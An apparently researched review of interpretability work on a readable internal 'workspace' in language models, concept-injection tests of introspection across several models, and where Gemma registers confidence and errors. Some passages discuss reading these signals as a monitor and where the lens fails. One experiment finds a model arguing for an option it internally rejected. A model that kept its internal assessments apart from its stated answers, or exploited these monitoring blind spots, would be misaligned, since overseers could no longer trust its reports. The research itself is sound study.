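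Other uses of the same information bypass the J-space. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space, a model that had read a Spanish passage named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at roughly the right width, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens until a question called for the count. A self-monitoring signal could also bypass the J-space. For example, a well-practised routine for correcting the model's own mistakes might work without any word for "mistake" appearing in the lens.

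Reporting also depends on moving content to the position where the model answers, as Garcia's counting experiment showed. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the band that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully between positions, and called them broadcast heads. Most are in the first half of the band. In a concept-injection test, ablating these heads cut the rate at which the model reported the injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating the same number of random heads at the same layers did not reduce it. On ordinary text, ablating the broadcast heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in reports.

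The band's contents also have different effects at different depths. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and removed the J-lens vector for that concept ("France" here). With the vector removed at layers 38 to 54, the model could still name the country, but when asked to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Removing the vector at layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely in both tasks. The early part of the band seems to help the model work with a concept, while the later part seems more closely tied to whether the model says it.

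### What post-training changes

The J-space is already present in the base model, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. Post-training changes its contents, especially while the model reads a user's message.

In one example, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout contained "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Gurnee and colleagues found similar differences in sets of seven to ten prompts about hazards, bereavement and answers the model had to withhold. The base model wrote similar replies, but the related concepts usually became prominent only once its own turn began.

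They interpret this as the Assistant, the character that post-training teaches the model to play, taking up more of the J-space. A base model has to predict the user's next words, but a post-trained model mostly does not, which may free those positions for preparing a reply. The user's message can therefore be a useful place for a monitor to read the model's assessment before the model has written anything.

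A warning about a dose concerns the user's situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested in three further experiments whether the J-space also carries assessments of the model's own behaviour.

### Three experiments on self-monitoring

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 system prompts assigning it one of 40 characters, such as a demon, a parent or a poet. They also used 12 long conversations in which the Assistant gradually drifted from Claude's usual behaviour. In both settings, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked in the lens's top ten at the token that opens the Assistant's turn. This did not happen when the system prompt simply identified the model as Claude, and the words never ranked highly in the base model on the same text.

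Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registers a departure from what it would normally say. "Disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the conversations and "fiction" only rarely, so the lens was not just repeating words from the text. But anyone reading a prompt that tells an assistant to play a demon could call the reply fictional. The signal might therefore be a description of the text that post-training makes the model more likely to represent. The drifting conversations are better evidence because their departure is gradual, though a reader could still notice it.

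The next experiment depends more directly on the model's own preferences. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When it had a clear preference, they started its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately after the words "Option A" or "Option B", the capitalised word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker in the base model. It was also much weaker when the reply began with the model's preferred option, a false statement, or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, such as higher food prices for a cost-of-living campaigner.

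Someone reading only the model's written answer would usually have missed this conflict. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. In 11% it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it backtracked only to say it had no preferences. By contrast, it defended false statements and wrong third-person choices only 3% of the time.

This is probably the best evidence of the three, because the prompt alone does not determine which option this model prefers. Surprise at an unlikely answer is also a poor explanation. A false statement should be surprising too, but it produced much less "BUT". More general conflict words, such as "false" and "despite", appeared after errors in both models, so they are less specific to the model's own preferences.

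**Failing to suppress a thought.** In the last experiment, both models had to copy a fixed sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested 40 concepts and, for comparison, also told the models to think about each one. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial under either instruction. The table shows how often other words reached the top five.

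| Words in the lens's top five | Post-trained, told not to think of it | Base, told not to think of it | Either model, told to think of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| "Damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

The words might appear because the model registers that it failed to keep the concept out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes them as though Claude were "recognizing its own lapse". In the paper, Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation more speculative than those of the other two experiments, because they have not shown that the failure itself causes the words. The instruction alone might produce them, since being told not to think of something could bring failure to mind whether or not the attempt succeeds.

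Separating these explanations would require comparing failed attempts with successful ones, and this experiment produced almost no successes. Elsewhere in the paper, telling the model that a concept was irrelevant kept it out of the lens more effectively than forbidding it, so repeating the experiment with that instruction might produce enough successes. If the failure words appeared only when the concept did, the self-monitoring interpretation would be much stronger.

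None of the three experiments removed the words from the J-space to see whether behaviour changed, so they show that the signals are readable but not that the model uses them. They also pooled readouts over most or all of the band, so they do not identify a best layer. When the model had to hold a concept in mind or do a sum while copying text, words for the activity, such as "thinking" and "math", appeared at earlier layers than the concept or the answer, which hints at an order within the band.

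Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, distinguish making information widely available from self-monitoring. They see good evidence that the J-space does the first and only preliminary signs of the second, which seem to arrive with post-training. They suggest testing whether the J-space encodes confidence, detected errors and the limits of the model's knowledge. Registering "damn" after an instruction does not show that a system would pass these tests, which resemble measures used in human studies.

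### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name a concept directly only if a single token stands for it. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. If a readout contains "fake" and "report", a reader can't tell from it whether the model regards a report as fake or intends to fake one. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that handles longer words, but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

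The lower boundary is uncertain for a different reason. The J-lens may miss content in early layers that the model could in principle report, because it uses a single average matrix to approximate all the layers between the one it reads and the output, and early layers have the most layers after them. The ambiguous-country experiment shows that processing changes around the start of the band, but it does not show that earlier layers lack reportable content. Finding no self-monitoring words below layer 38 is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet computed the signal.

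It is also unclear whether the band holds one workspace or many influential states. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that the paper identifies a privileged set of representations, but they are less sure that these form a unified stream with shared mechanisms for entry and use. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on output, so it could collect states that influence the model in unrelated ways. The broadcast heads suggest some shared mechanisms, but Butlin and colleagues find that evidence inconclusive.

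Tests on other models support the existence of a readable working space more strongly than these exact boundaries. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the commentary that the paper's core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He is less convinced by the details of the space's structure, some of which may not carry over between models. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the final answer, so those prompts gave less support for two distinct steps. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives.

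*J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two much older and smaller models. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This challenges the claim that the J-lens is generally the better tool, although the comparison depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of Sonnet 4.5, though it was better at recovering concepts that the model used but did not say. They studied large production models and do not know whether small ones have a comparable workspace.

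*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides fitted lenses for eight models, so other researchers can measure the band directly. The 38% to 92% range was measured in Sonnet 4.5 and is only a starting guess for another model until someone measures the band there.

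## At what depth does a model notice a change made to its own activations?

Concept injection is the most direct way to test where a model notices a change to its activations, because the experimenter knows what was changed and at which layer. If a researcher adds a vector for "bread" and the model then reports an unexpected thought about bread, it can't have got that from the prompt. The injection depths reported to work best vary widely, from about 3% to 67% of the way through the network. The layers that respond to an injection are easier to pin down, though the most detailed tracing so far comes from a single model.

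### Three tests in Claude

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To build the injected vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average of the activations recorded the same way for other words. The injection started just before the question and continued while the model answered.

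A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed a thought before writing the word for it, and named the right concept. The requirement about timing excludes cases where the model inferred the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. They made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections mostly went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the concept dominate the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" might describe a speck of dust.

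Opus 4.1 was most successful at noticing injected concepts when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers. After later injections, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting that it had noticed anything, or reported it only afterward. In one reply, it denied detecting anything, compared its mental state to its "typical amphitheaters", and only then corrected itself. An injection this late seems to make the model more likely to use the word, but leaves too few layers for the model to notice anything odd.

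In two other tests, Lindsey injected the vector only over an earlier sentence. In the first, models could name the word they were "thinking about" and still copy the sentence accurately. This worked best at the same two-thirds layer. In the second, Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident, but Opus 4.1 more often said it was intended when "bread" had been injected over the preceding sentence. Injecting it after the forced word had no similar effect, so the model apparently compares the word with what its earlier activations had prepared it to say.

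The forced-word test worked best when the injection was slightly past the model's halfway point, and injecting at the two-thirds layer had little effect. Opus 4.1 therefore has no single depth at which it checks its own states. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is that the model has multiple narrow mechanisms, each serving a particular kind of report.

These injection depths are hard to interpret for two reasons. Lindsey extracted and injected each vector at the same layer, so injection at a layer may work well because that layer represents the concept clearly or because later layers respond strongly to a disturbance there. The main test also required the model to both notice and name the concept, and each ability may work best at a different injection depth. To find the layers that detect the change, a researcher has to intervene after the injection.

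### How Gemma gets from an injection to an answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the process in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. The researchers relied on transcoders, trained substitutes for a model's MLPs that break each MLP's output into many separate features. The main steps are:

1. The experimenter adds the concept vector at layer 37 (60% depth).
2. In the layers just after the injection, features called evidence carriers become more active. They are most concentrated at layer 38. Each responds to disturbances in its own preferred direction, and responds more as the injection gets stronger.
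3. The carriers suppress features called gates, which lie in layers 45 to 61 (73% to 98% depth). In an ordinary run the gates are active and push the model towards answering "No".
4. With the gates suppressed, the default "No" weakens and the model can report an injection.

A typical gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active whether the experimenter adds a vector or subtracts it. A single feature cannot produce this pattern by itself, because its activation can only rise or only fall as the injection grows along one direction. Two carriers working together can. Suppose x is the injection strength, one carrier responds to positive values and another to negative values, and both suppress the gate:

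gate = max(0, 10 − 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, −x))

In an invented example, the gate's value is 10 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 3 or −3. This illustrates why the circuit needs an intermediate step. A real disturbance can point in a huge number of directions, and the researchers count hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers.

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed parts of this circuit. "Resetting" a component means giving it the value it has without an injection.

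| Intervention | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the MLP at layer 45 | Detection | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Reset the top-ranked gates | Detection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Reset the top-ranked gates | Naming the concept | 57.7% | 46.2% |
| Copy suppressed gate values into runs without an injection | False reports of an injection | 0% | up to 25.1% |

In the last row, copying the gate values made the model claim an injection in up to a quarter of trials, even though nothing had been injected. The model's answer therefore depends on the state of the gates, whether or not anything was injected. Resetting the features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so Gemma seems to report an injection mainly by suppressing a "No" answer.

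Layer 45 is also a better candidate than layer 37 for where the model notices the change. When the researchers moved the injection from layer 37 to layer 29, resetting the MLP at layer 45 still caused the largest drop in detection.

The evidence for the carriers is less direct. Resetting all of them roughly doubled the activity of the main gate, which confirms that they suppress it. Resetting only the top-ranked carriers reduced detection modestly, which is expected if a very large number of carriers each contribute a little. The role of attention is also unclear. Removing whole attention layers barely affected detection in Gemma, but ablating the broadcast heads in Sonnet 4.5 sharply reduced reports of an injected concept. The Sonnet test measured whether the model reported the concept itself, and this may depend on attention more than noticing a change does.

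### Noticing and naming happen at different depths

To measure naming separately, the researchers began Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let the model fill in the word. Detection was highest for injections in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late layers. Late injections do well at naming simply because a "bread" vector added near the output makes the word "bread" more likely. Resetting the gates hurt naming much less than detection, so the two abilities depend on largely separate parts of the network.

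A score that requires a model to both detect an injection and name it can peak at a depth where neither ability is at its best. Suppose that at 50%, 60% and 80% depth, a model detects injections in 50%, 40% and 10% of trials and names them in 20%, 50% and 80%. If detection and naming are independent, it does both in 10%, 20% and 8% of trials. The combined score is highest at 60% depth, though detection peaks at 50% and naming at 80%. Lindsey's two-thirds figure comes from a combined score, and the researchers who studied Gemma chose layer 37 because it gave the highest combined rate.

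Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that the mechanism that notices an injection has no access to its content. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. Both models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess from both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, but they tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the concept was.

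The timing of Qwen's answers fits this account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. Stopping the injection before the reply began left detection almost unchanged but reduced mentions of the concept for injections at layer 50 and beyond. The model seems to detect the injection early and then guess the concept, getting it right when the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word.

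Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that some information about the content survives. They removed the vector before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. The model had to answer with a digit, so a tendency to say "bread" could not produce the answer. Using the logit lens to read the digits at layer 62, they recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of the 3.17 that perfect identification would give. In that condition the model picked out "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

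If a model notices a change to its activations without registering the content, there are two depths to look for, one where it detects the change and one where it identifies the concept, such as bread. Layer 45 in Gemma would still be an answer for detection, because the ablation evidence there concerns detection. A best layer chosen by a score that combines detection and identification would not describe either.

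### What preference training adds

Gemma's base model also reports injections, but about as often without one (42.3% of trials) as with one (about 40%). The post-trained model detected about 39% of injections at the strength used for the circuit experiments and made no false reports. Post-training therefore removed the false reports without much changing the rate of correct ones, as one would expect if it had added a default "No" that only an unusual state can override.

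*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares checkpoints published after each stage of OLMo-3.1-32B's training to find which stage produces the ability to detect changes to activations. The detection rate minus the false-report rate was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. It rose to +9.8 points after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the preferred one.

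The effect seems to depend on the comparison between answers. In the researchers' own short training runs, DPO gave +14.4 points, but shuffling which answer counted as preferred reduced this to +0.6, and training on the preferred answers alone gave −13.5. The subject of the training data mattered much less. Removing any one domain preserved the effect, so the model evidently did not need examples about injected thoughts.

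The claim that preference training creates the *circuit* combines evidence from different models. The stage-by-stage results describe how OLMo answers, while the gates were found in Gemma, where the main gate's characteristic pattern is much weaker in the base model. A short round of DPO on Gemma's base model also produced above-chance detection, which strengthens the claim. It is still unknown why learning to compare answers would have this effect.

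### Why Qwen answers "no" when its late layers favour "yes"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a vector at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen's 64, then made detection harder by removing it before they asked about it. The text was identical with and without the injection, so Qwen could detect it only from the states it had stored while reading the previous turn.

The logit lens showed a tendency towards "yes" from about layer 48, and at layers 58 to 62 the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. With a plain question and no supporting material, however, the final probability of "yes" was just 0.3% after an injection, compared with 0.2% without one.

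These readings are compatible because the lens at layer 60 shows what the answer would be if processing stopped there, and later layers can still add to the scores. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 4 points at layer 61, which gives "yes" a probability of about 98%. If the remaining layers shift the balance by 10 points towards "no", "yes" trails by 6 and its probability falls to about 0.2%. These numbers are only an illustration, but the real curves also fall sharply over the last two or three layers.

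The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document that explained how attention gives a model access to its earlier states and contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Without an injection, the document raised the probability from 0.2% to 0.8%. The document must have increased the injection's influence on the answer, as well as making the model slightly more willing to say "yes". Greater willingness alone should have multiplied both probabilities by a similar factor, and a fourfold increase would have taken 0.3% to little more than 1%.

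The improvement does not always come from the document's content. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, accuracy was 68% with no document and highest, at 84%, with meaningless filler text. A prompt that helps reveal the signal in one model can also produce false reports in another. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model reported an injection in 97% of runs that had none.

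The late fall is more consistent than the effect of prompting. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw it in Qwen-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Lederman and Mahowald found it in their two larger models, in trials where the model denied any injection. In the middle layers of those trials, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value, before later layers lowered it again.

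It is not settled why models often fail to report injected changes. Post-training may discourage them from claiming unusual abilities, text about AI systems may make such claims seem unlikely, or models may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test these explanations, but results from Gemma favour the first. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, though false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector to every run raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts with no false reports, so Gemma could evidently detect many more injections than it normally reported.

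A mechanism similar to Gemma's gates could explain Qwen's late fall, since both favour "no" and some of the gates lie in Gemma's last few layers. But the gates begin at 73% depth, while Qwen's lens still strongly favours "yes" beyond 90%. To establish that the mechanisms are similar, someone would have to find and alter such features in Qwen.

### A general push towards "yes"

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say "yes" to any question. When the model was asked whether it detected a thought, injecting at layer 0 seemed to give 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on that question and by 3.22 on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation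 of 0.999.

In this model, the layer that seemed best for detection was just the layer where an injected vector pushed hardest towards "yes". Larger models do better on the same kind of control. Lindsey found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In Lederman and Mahowald's models, injections lowered the relative probability of "yes" on such questions but raised it on the detection question.

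Unrelated questions are a lenient control, though. Lederman and Mahowald also asked their models whether *another* model had received an injection. At many injection layers, the models said "yes" as often as they did about themselves. Even at one of the better layers, a strong injection led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The models still said "yes" more often to the real question at the better layers, so the bias toward "yes" does not fully explain their answers.

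A plot of detection against injection depth should show how much more often a model reports an injection in itself than in another model. This difference could peak at a different depth from the raw detection rate. Lindsey's control questions had nothing to do with injection, so they cannot rule out a bias at the two-thirds layer toward saying yes specifically to questions about injection.

A related objection is that injections make a model uncertain, and an uncertain model is less firm in saying "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some support for this. After an injection, answers to obvious questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, answers to these harder questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection.

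Two results suggest that uncertainty isn't the full explanation. With the introspection document, answers to the injection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than answers to any of the confusing questions. Random vectors of the same size shifted answers to the injection question by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. If a large disturbance shifted the answers just by making the model uncertain, the random vectors should have had a larger effect.

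Concept vectors could still act partly by changing the model's confidence. In Gemma, the direction separating easily detected concepts from the rest is associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Giving easily detected concepts the values of poorly detected ones along this direction reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping their values along this direction and replacing everything else instead reduced it to 44.4%, so if this direction represents confidence, confidence is only part of the signal.

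To the extent that uncertainty explains the effect, Qwen's layer 48 would be where the model begins to settle any yes-or-no question it is unsure about. Running the lens on the snake question at each layer would help show whether the injection signal appears at a depth of its own.

### Something unusual, from an unknown source

In Lindsey's main test, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must mention it constantly. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of these trials, but in only 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and in none of the ordinary trials.

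Giving models a separate option for prompt manipulation did not solve the problem. Under one version of the question, Llama 3.1 70B labelled real injections as injections 40.2% of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6% of the time, so it noticed something in most cases but could not tell where it came from. Qwen-32B showed a similar limitation in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, where it performed about as well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to the model's weights.

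Models can be sensitive to the size of a disturbance without identifying its source. Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A general bias towards answering "yes" cannot explain this result, because the model had to answer with a sentence number.

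Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulative prompt also changes a model's hidden states. A model that confuses such a prompt with an injection may have access to its states but be wrong about what changed them. The depth of the injection may matter too. Singh and colleagues got their best results from injections at layers 2 to 8. A disturbance that early passes through almost the whole network, as a change in the words would, so the two may be especially hard to tell apart.

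If Singh and colleagues are right, Gemma's layer 45 detects anything unusual, whatever the source. A manipulative prompt should then suppress the same gates as an injection, which researchers could test directly. Such a signal might be useful to a monitor as a general alarm, but it would be poor evidence that somebody had tampered with the model's activations.

### Does a detector amount to introspection?

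Even a model that could identify the source perfectly might not satisfy Singh and colleagues. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could be reliable, and its output would depend on the model's internal state, but it would not need any representation of that state. It would work like any other feature detector, such as one for French text, except that its output would be a sentence about the model.

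The circuit in Gemma is more elaborate than this rule. It combines evidence from many directions, and the researchers ruled out the length of the injected vector as an explanation. But complexity alone doesn't show that the circuit represents the model's own processing. Singh and colleagues suggest three better signs. The state should respond to the right range of cases, other processes should use it as information about the model, and it should be distinguishable from the cue that triggers it.

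Gemma partly meets the first of these, since different concepts activate different carriers but converge on a common set of gates. The second is mostly unresolved. The gates affect whether the model says "yes" or "no" about an injection, but the circuit experiments do not show the model using them to hedge, recheck an answer or change course. The results with manipulative prompts are discouraging for the third, though that experiment did not examine the gates.

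Pearson-Vogel and colleagues now claim only what they call "concept-specific intervention reporting", in which the injected representation persists and later processing uses it to answer the question. This doesn't require a second-order state. It seems the safest description of the evidence from Qwen. A stronger description of Gemma would need evidence that the gates do more than control one kind of answer.

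This dispute affects how to interpret the measured depths, but not the measurements themselves. The MLP at layer 45 affects detection either way. But if the circuit is an ordinary feature detector, there is no reason to expect confidence, error or deception to register at the same depth, because each could have its own detector.

### Why the best injection depths disagree

The table lists the injection depth that worked best in each experiment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not appear because they injected over a range of layers at once.

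| Study | Model | Best injection depth | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 67% | Notice and name the concept |
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | just over 50% | Judge whether it meant to say a word |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 60% (layer 37 of 62) | Notice and name the concept |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 32% (layer 30 of 94) | Notice |
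| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 24% (layer 30 of 126) | Notice |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 6% (layer 2 of 32) | Find the altered sentence among ten |
| Singh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 3% (layer 2 of 80) | Tell an injection from an ordinary run |

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring, since noticing alone seems to peak earlier than noticing and naming together. The size of the vector probably matters too. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to a fixed length before multiplying it by the chosen strength, and Singh and colleagues did the same for most of their models. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length disturbs it much more at layer 2 than at layer 40. Early injections could therefore score better just because they are relatively stronger.

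The experiments also differ in which tokens receive the injection. In Hahami and colleagues' sentence test, the model identified the altered sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing, but injections from layer 11 onwards gave results no better than chance. The vector was added only at the sentence's own tokens, so attention had to carry information about it to the position where the model answers. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention most towards the correct sentence, but turning this into an answer took many more layers. In a version with five sentences, the lens showed the right number in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, while the disturbance faded. A late injection leaves too few layers for these steps.

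In Lindsey's main test, the vector was also present at the position where the model answered, so the model did not have to carry it there from earlier text. This may be why injection could succeed at a much later layer. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in the test where Opus 4.1 copied a sentence, the vector was also injected only over earlier text, and injection still worked best two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

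Findings are more consistent about which layers respond. The most important MLP in Gemma is at 73% depth, and in Qwen-32B the logit lens first shows a tendency towards "yes" at about 75%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct sentence number is nearly as readable as it gets by 63%, even though the injection was near the very start. Only the Gemma figure comes from an intervention on the responding layer. The other two come from the logit lens, so detection may happen earlier in those models.

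## Where does a model register confidence and errors in its answers?

Concept injection tests whether a model detects a disturbance introduced from outside, whereas confidence is a signal the model could use every time it answers a question. In Gemma 3 27B, a signal that affects the model's stated confidence forms at about 34% to 40% depth, well before the layer-45 circuit (73%) that detects injections in the same model. The confidence signal forms at the token just after the answer, and the model uses other tokens for other decisions.

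### Two accounts of confidence

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model assigns a probability of 50% to 1887, 40% to 1889 and 10% to all other years combined. It answers 1887, which is wrong. On a first-order account, the model's confidence is a readout of those same probabilities. The model can report that it is only 50% sure, but it cannot rate another answer above the one it gave, because it gave the most probable one.

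On a second-order account, the model evaluates its finished answer separately, using partly different information. If the answer was 1887, this evaluation might give 1887 a probability of 35% and 1889 a probability of 55%, which would be grounds to reject 1887. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this with human memory, where someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

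They also argue that a first-order system has no basis for detecting errors, which is slightly too strong. If the top answer has a probability of only 30%, it is probably wrong, and a first-order system could flag it as wrong. But such a system can't rate another answer as more probable than the one it chose. A model that flags some of its answers as wrong is therefore second-order only if the flags depend on something other than the probability of the answer.

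### How Gemma arrives at a stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model gave its rating after the colon that ended the prompt. It might work out the rating only at that colon, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer right after reading it, store the result and retrieve it at the colon. At each point in the text, the model can attend only to what came before, so whatever it stores at the line break can't be a response to the request for a rating, which comes later.

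The researchers used five interventions to choose between these accounts. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between the 25 questions the model rated highest and the 25 it rated lowest, all answered correctly. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 at the line break and at layers 30 to 35 (48% to 56% depth) at the final colon. If the model computed its confidence only at the colon, steering at the line break should have had no effect.

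Because steering can create unnatural states, the patching experiment used Gemma's own activations. The researchers blanked out the answer by replacing its input vectors with averages, and the confidence ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring only the line break's original activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none.

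The model uses the state at the line break and doesn't just store a copy there of something it reads elsewhere. Mean ablation, which replaced that state with an average over high- and low-confidence questions, partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25.

Another possibility is that the line break stores the answer itself, such as "1889", and that later layers compute the confidence rating from it. To test this, the researchers swapped line-break activations between questions. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar confidence, which also brought in a different answer.

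Attention-blocking experiments suggest that the confidence signal passes from the answer to the line break, and then to the final colon. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token, so the model does not seem to recompute its confidence at the colon. In a shortened prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28.

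In the full prompt, blocking attention to the line break from the colon alone had no effect, probably because the more than a hundred tokens between them can relay the signal. Blocking attention to the line break from every later token changed about 20% of ratings.

These results are strong evidence that Gemma stores a confidence signal just after its answer, but that signal is not the only source of the rating. One patch restored about a quarter of the lost confidence, and blocking any single route through the line break left most ratings intact. The central finding also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for Gemma, on maths and multiple-choice questions.

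The stored signal contains information beyond the answer's probability. Six summaries of the answer tokens' probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and layer 40 activations at the line break explained a further 38%. This favours a second-order account, but the extra information did not make the ratings more accurate. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The rating may partly reflect the model's familiarity with a topic, or its habits in using the scale, rather than a better check of the answer.

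### Which errors does Gemma catch?

The error-detection study tests this more directly. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions. It was then shown each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on layer-30 activations at the line break after the answer and compared it with signals from the model's outputs. The table gives AUROCs for two predictions about Gemma's wrong answers. The "strength of its verdict" is the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model judged its own answer.

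| Predictor | Will Gemma flag this wrong answer? (1,764 answers) | If it changes a wrong answer, will the new one be right? (856 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.530 | 0.518 |
| Stated confidence | 0.703 | 0.524 |
| Strength of its verdict | not used | 0.531 |
| The output signals above, combined | 0.715 | 0.475 |
| Layer-30 probe alone | 0.958 | 0.614 |
| Output signals and probe together | 0.948 | 0.605 |

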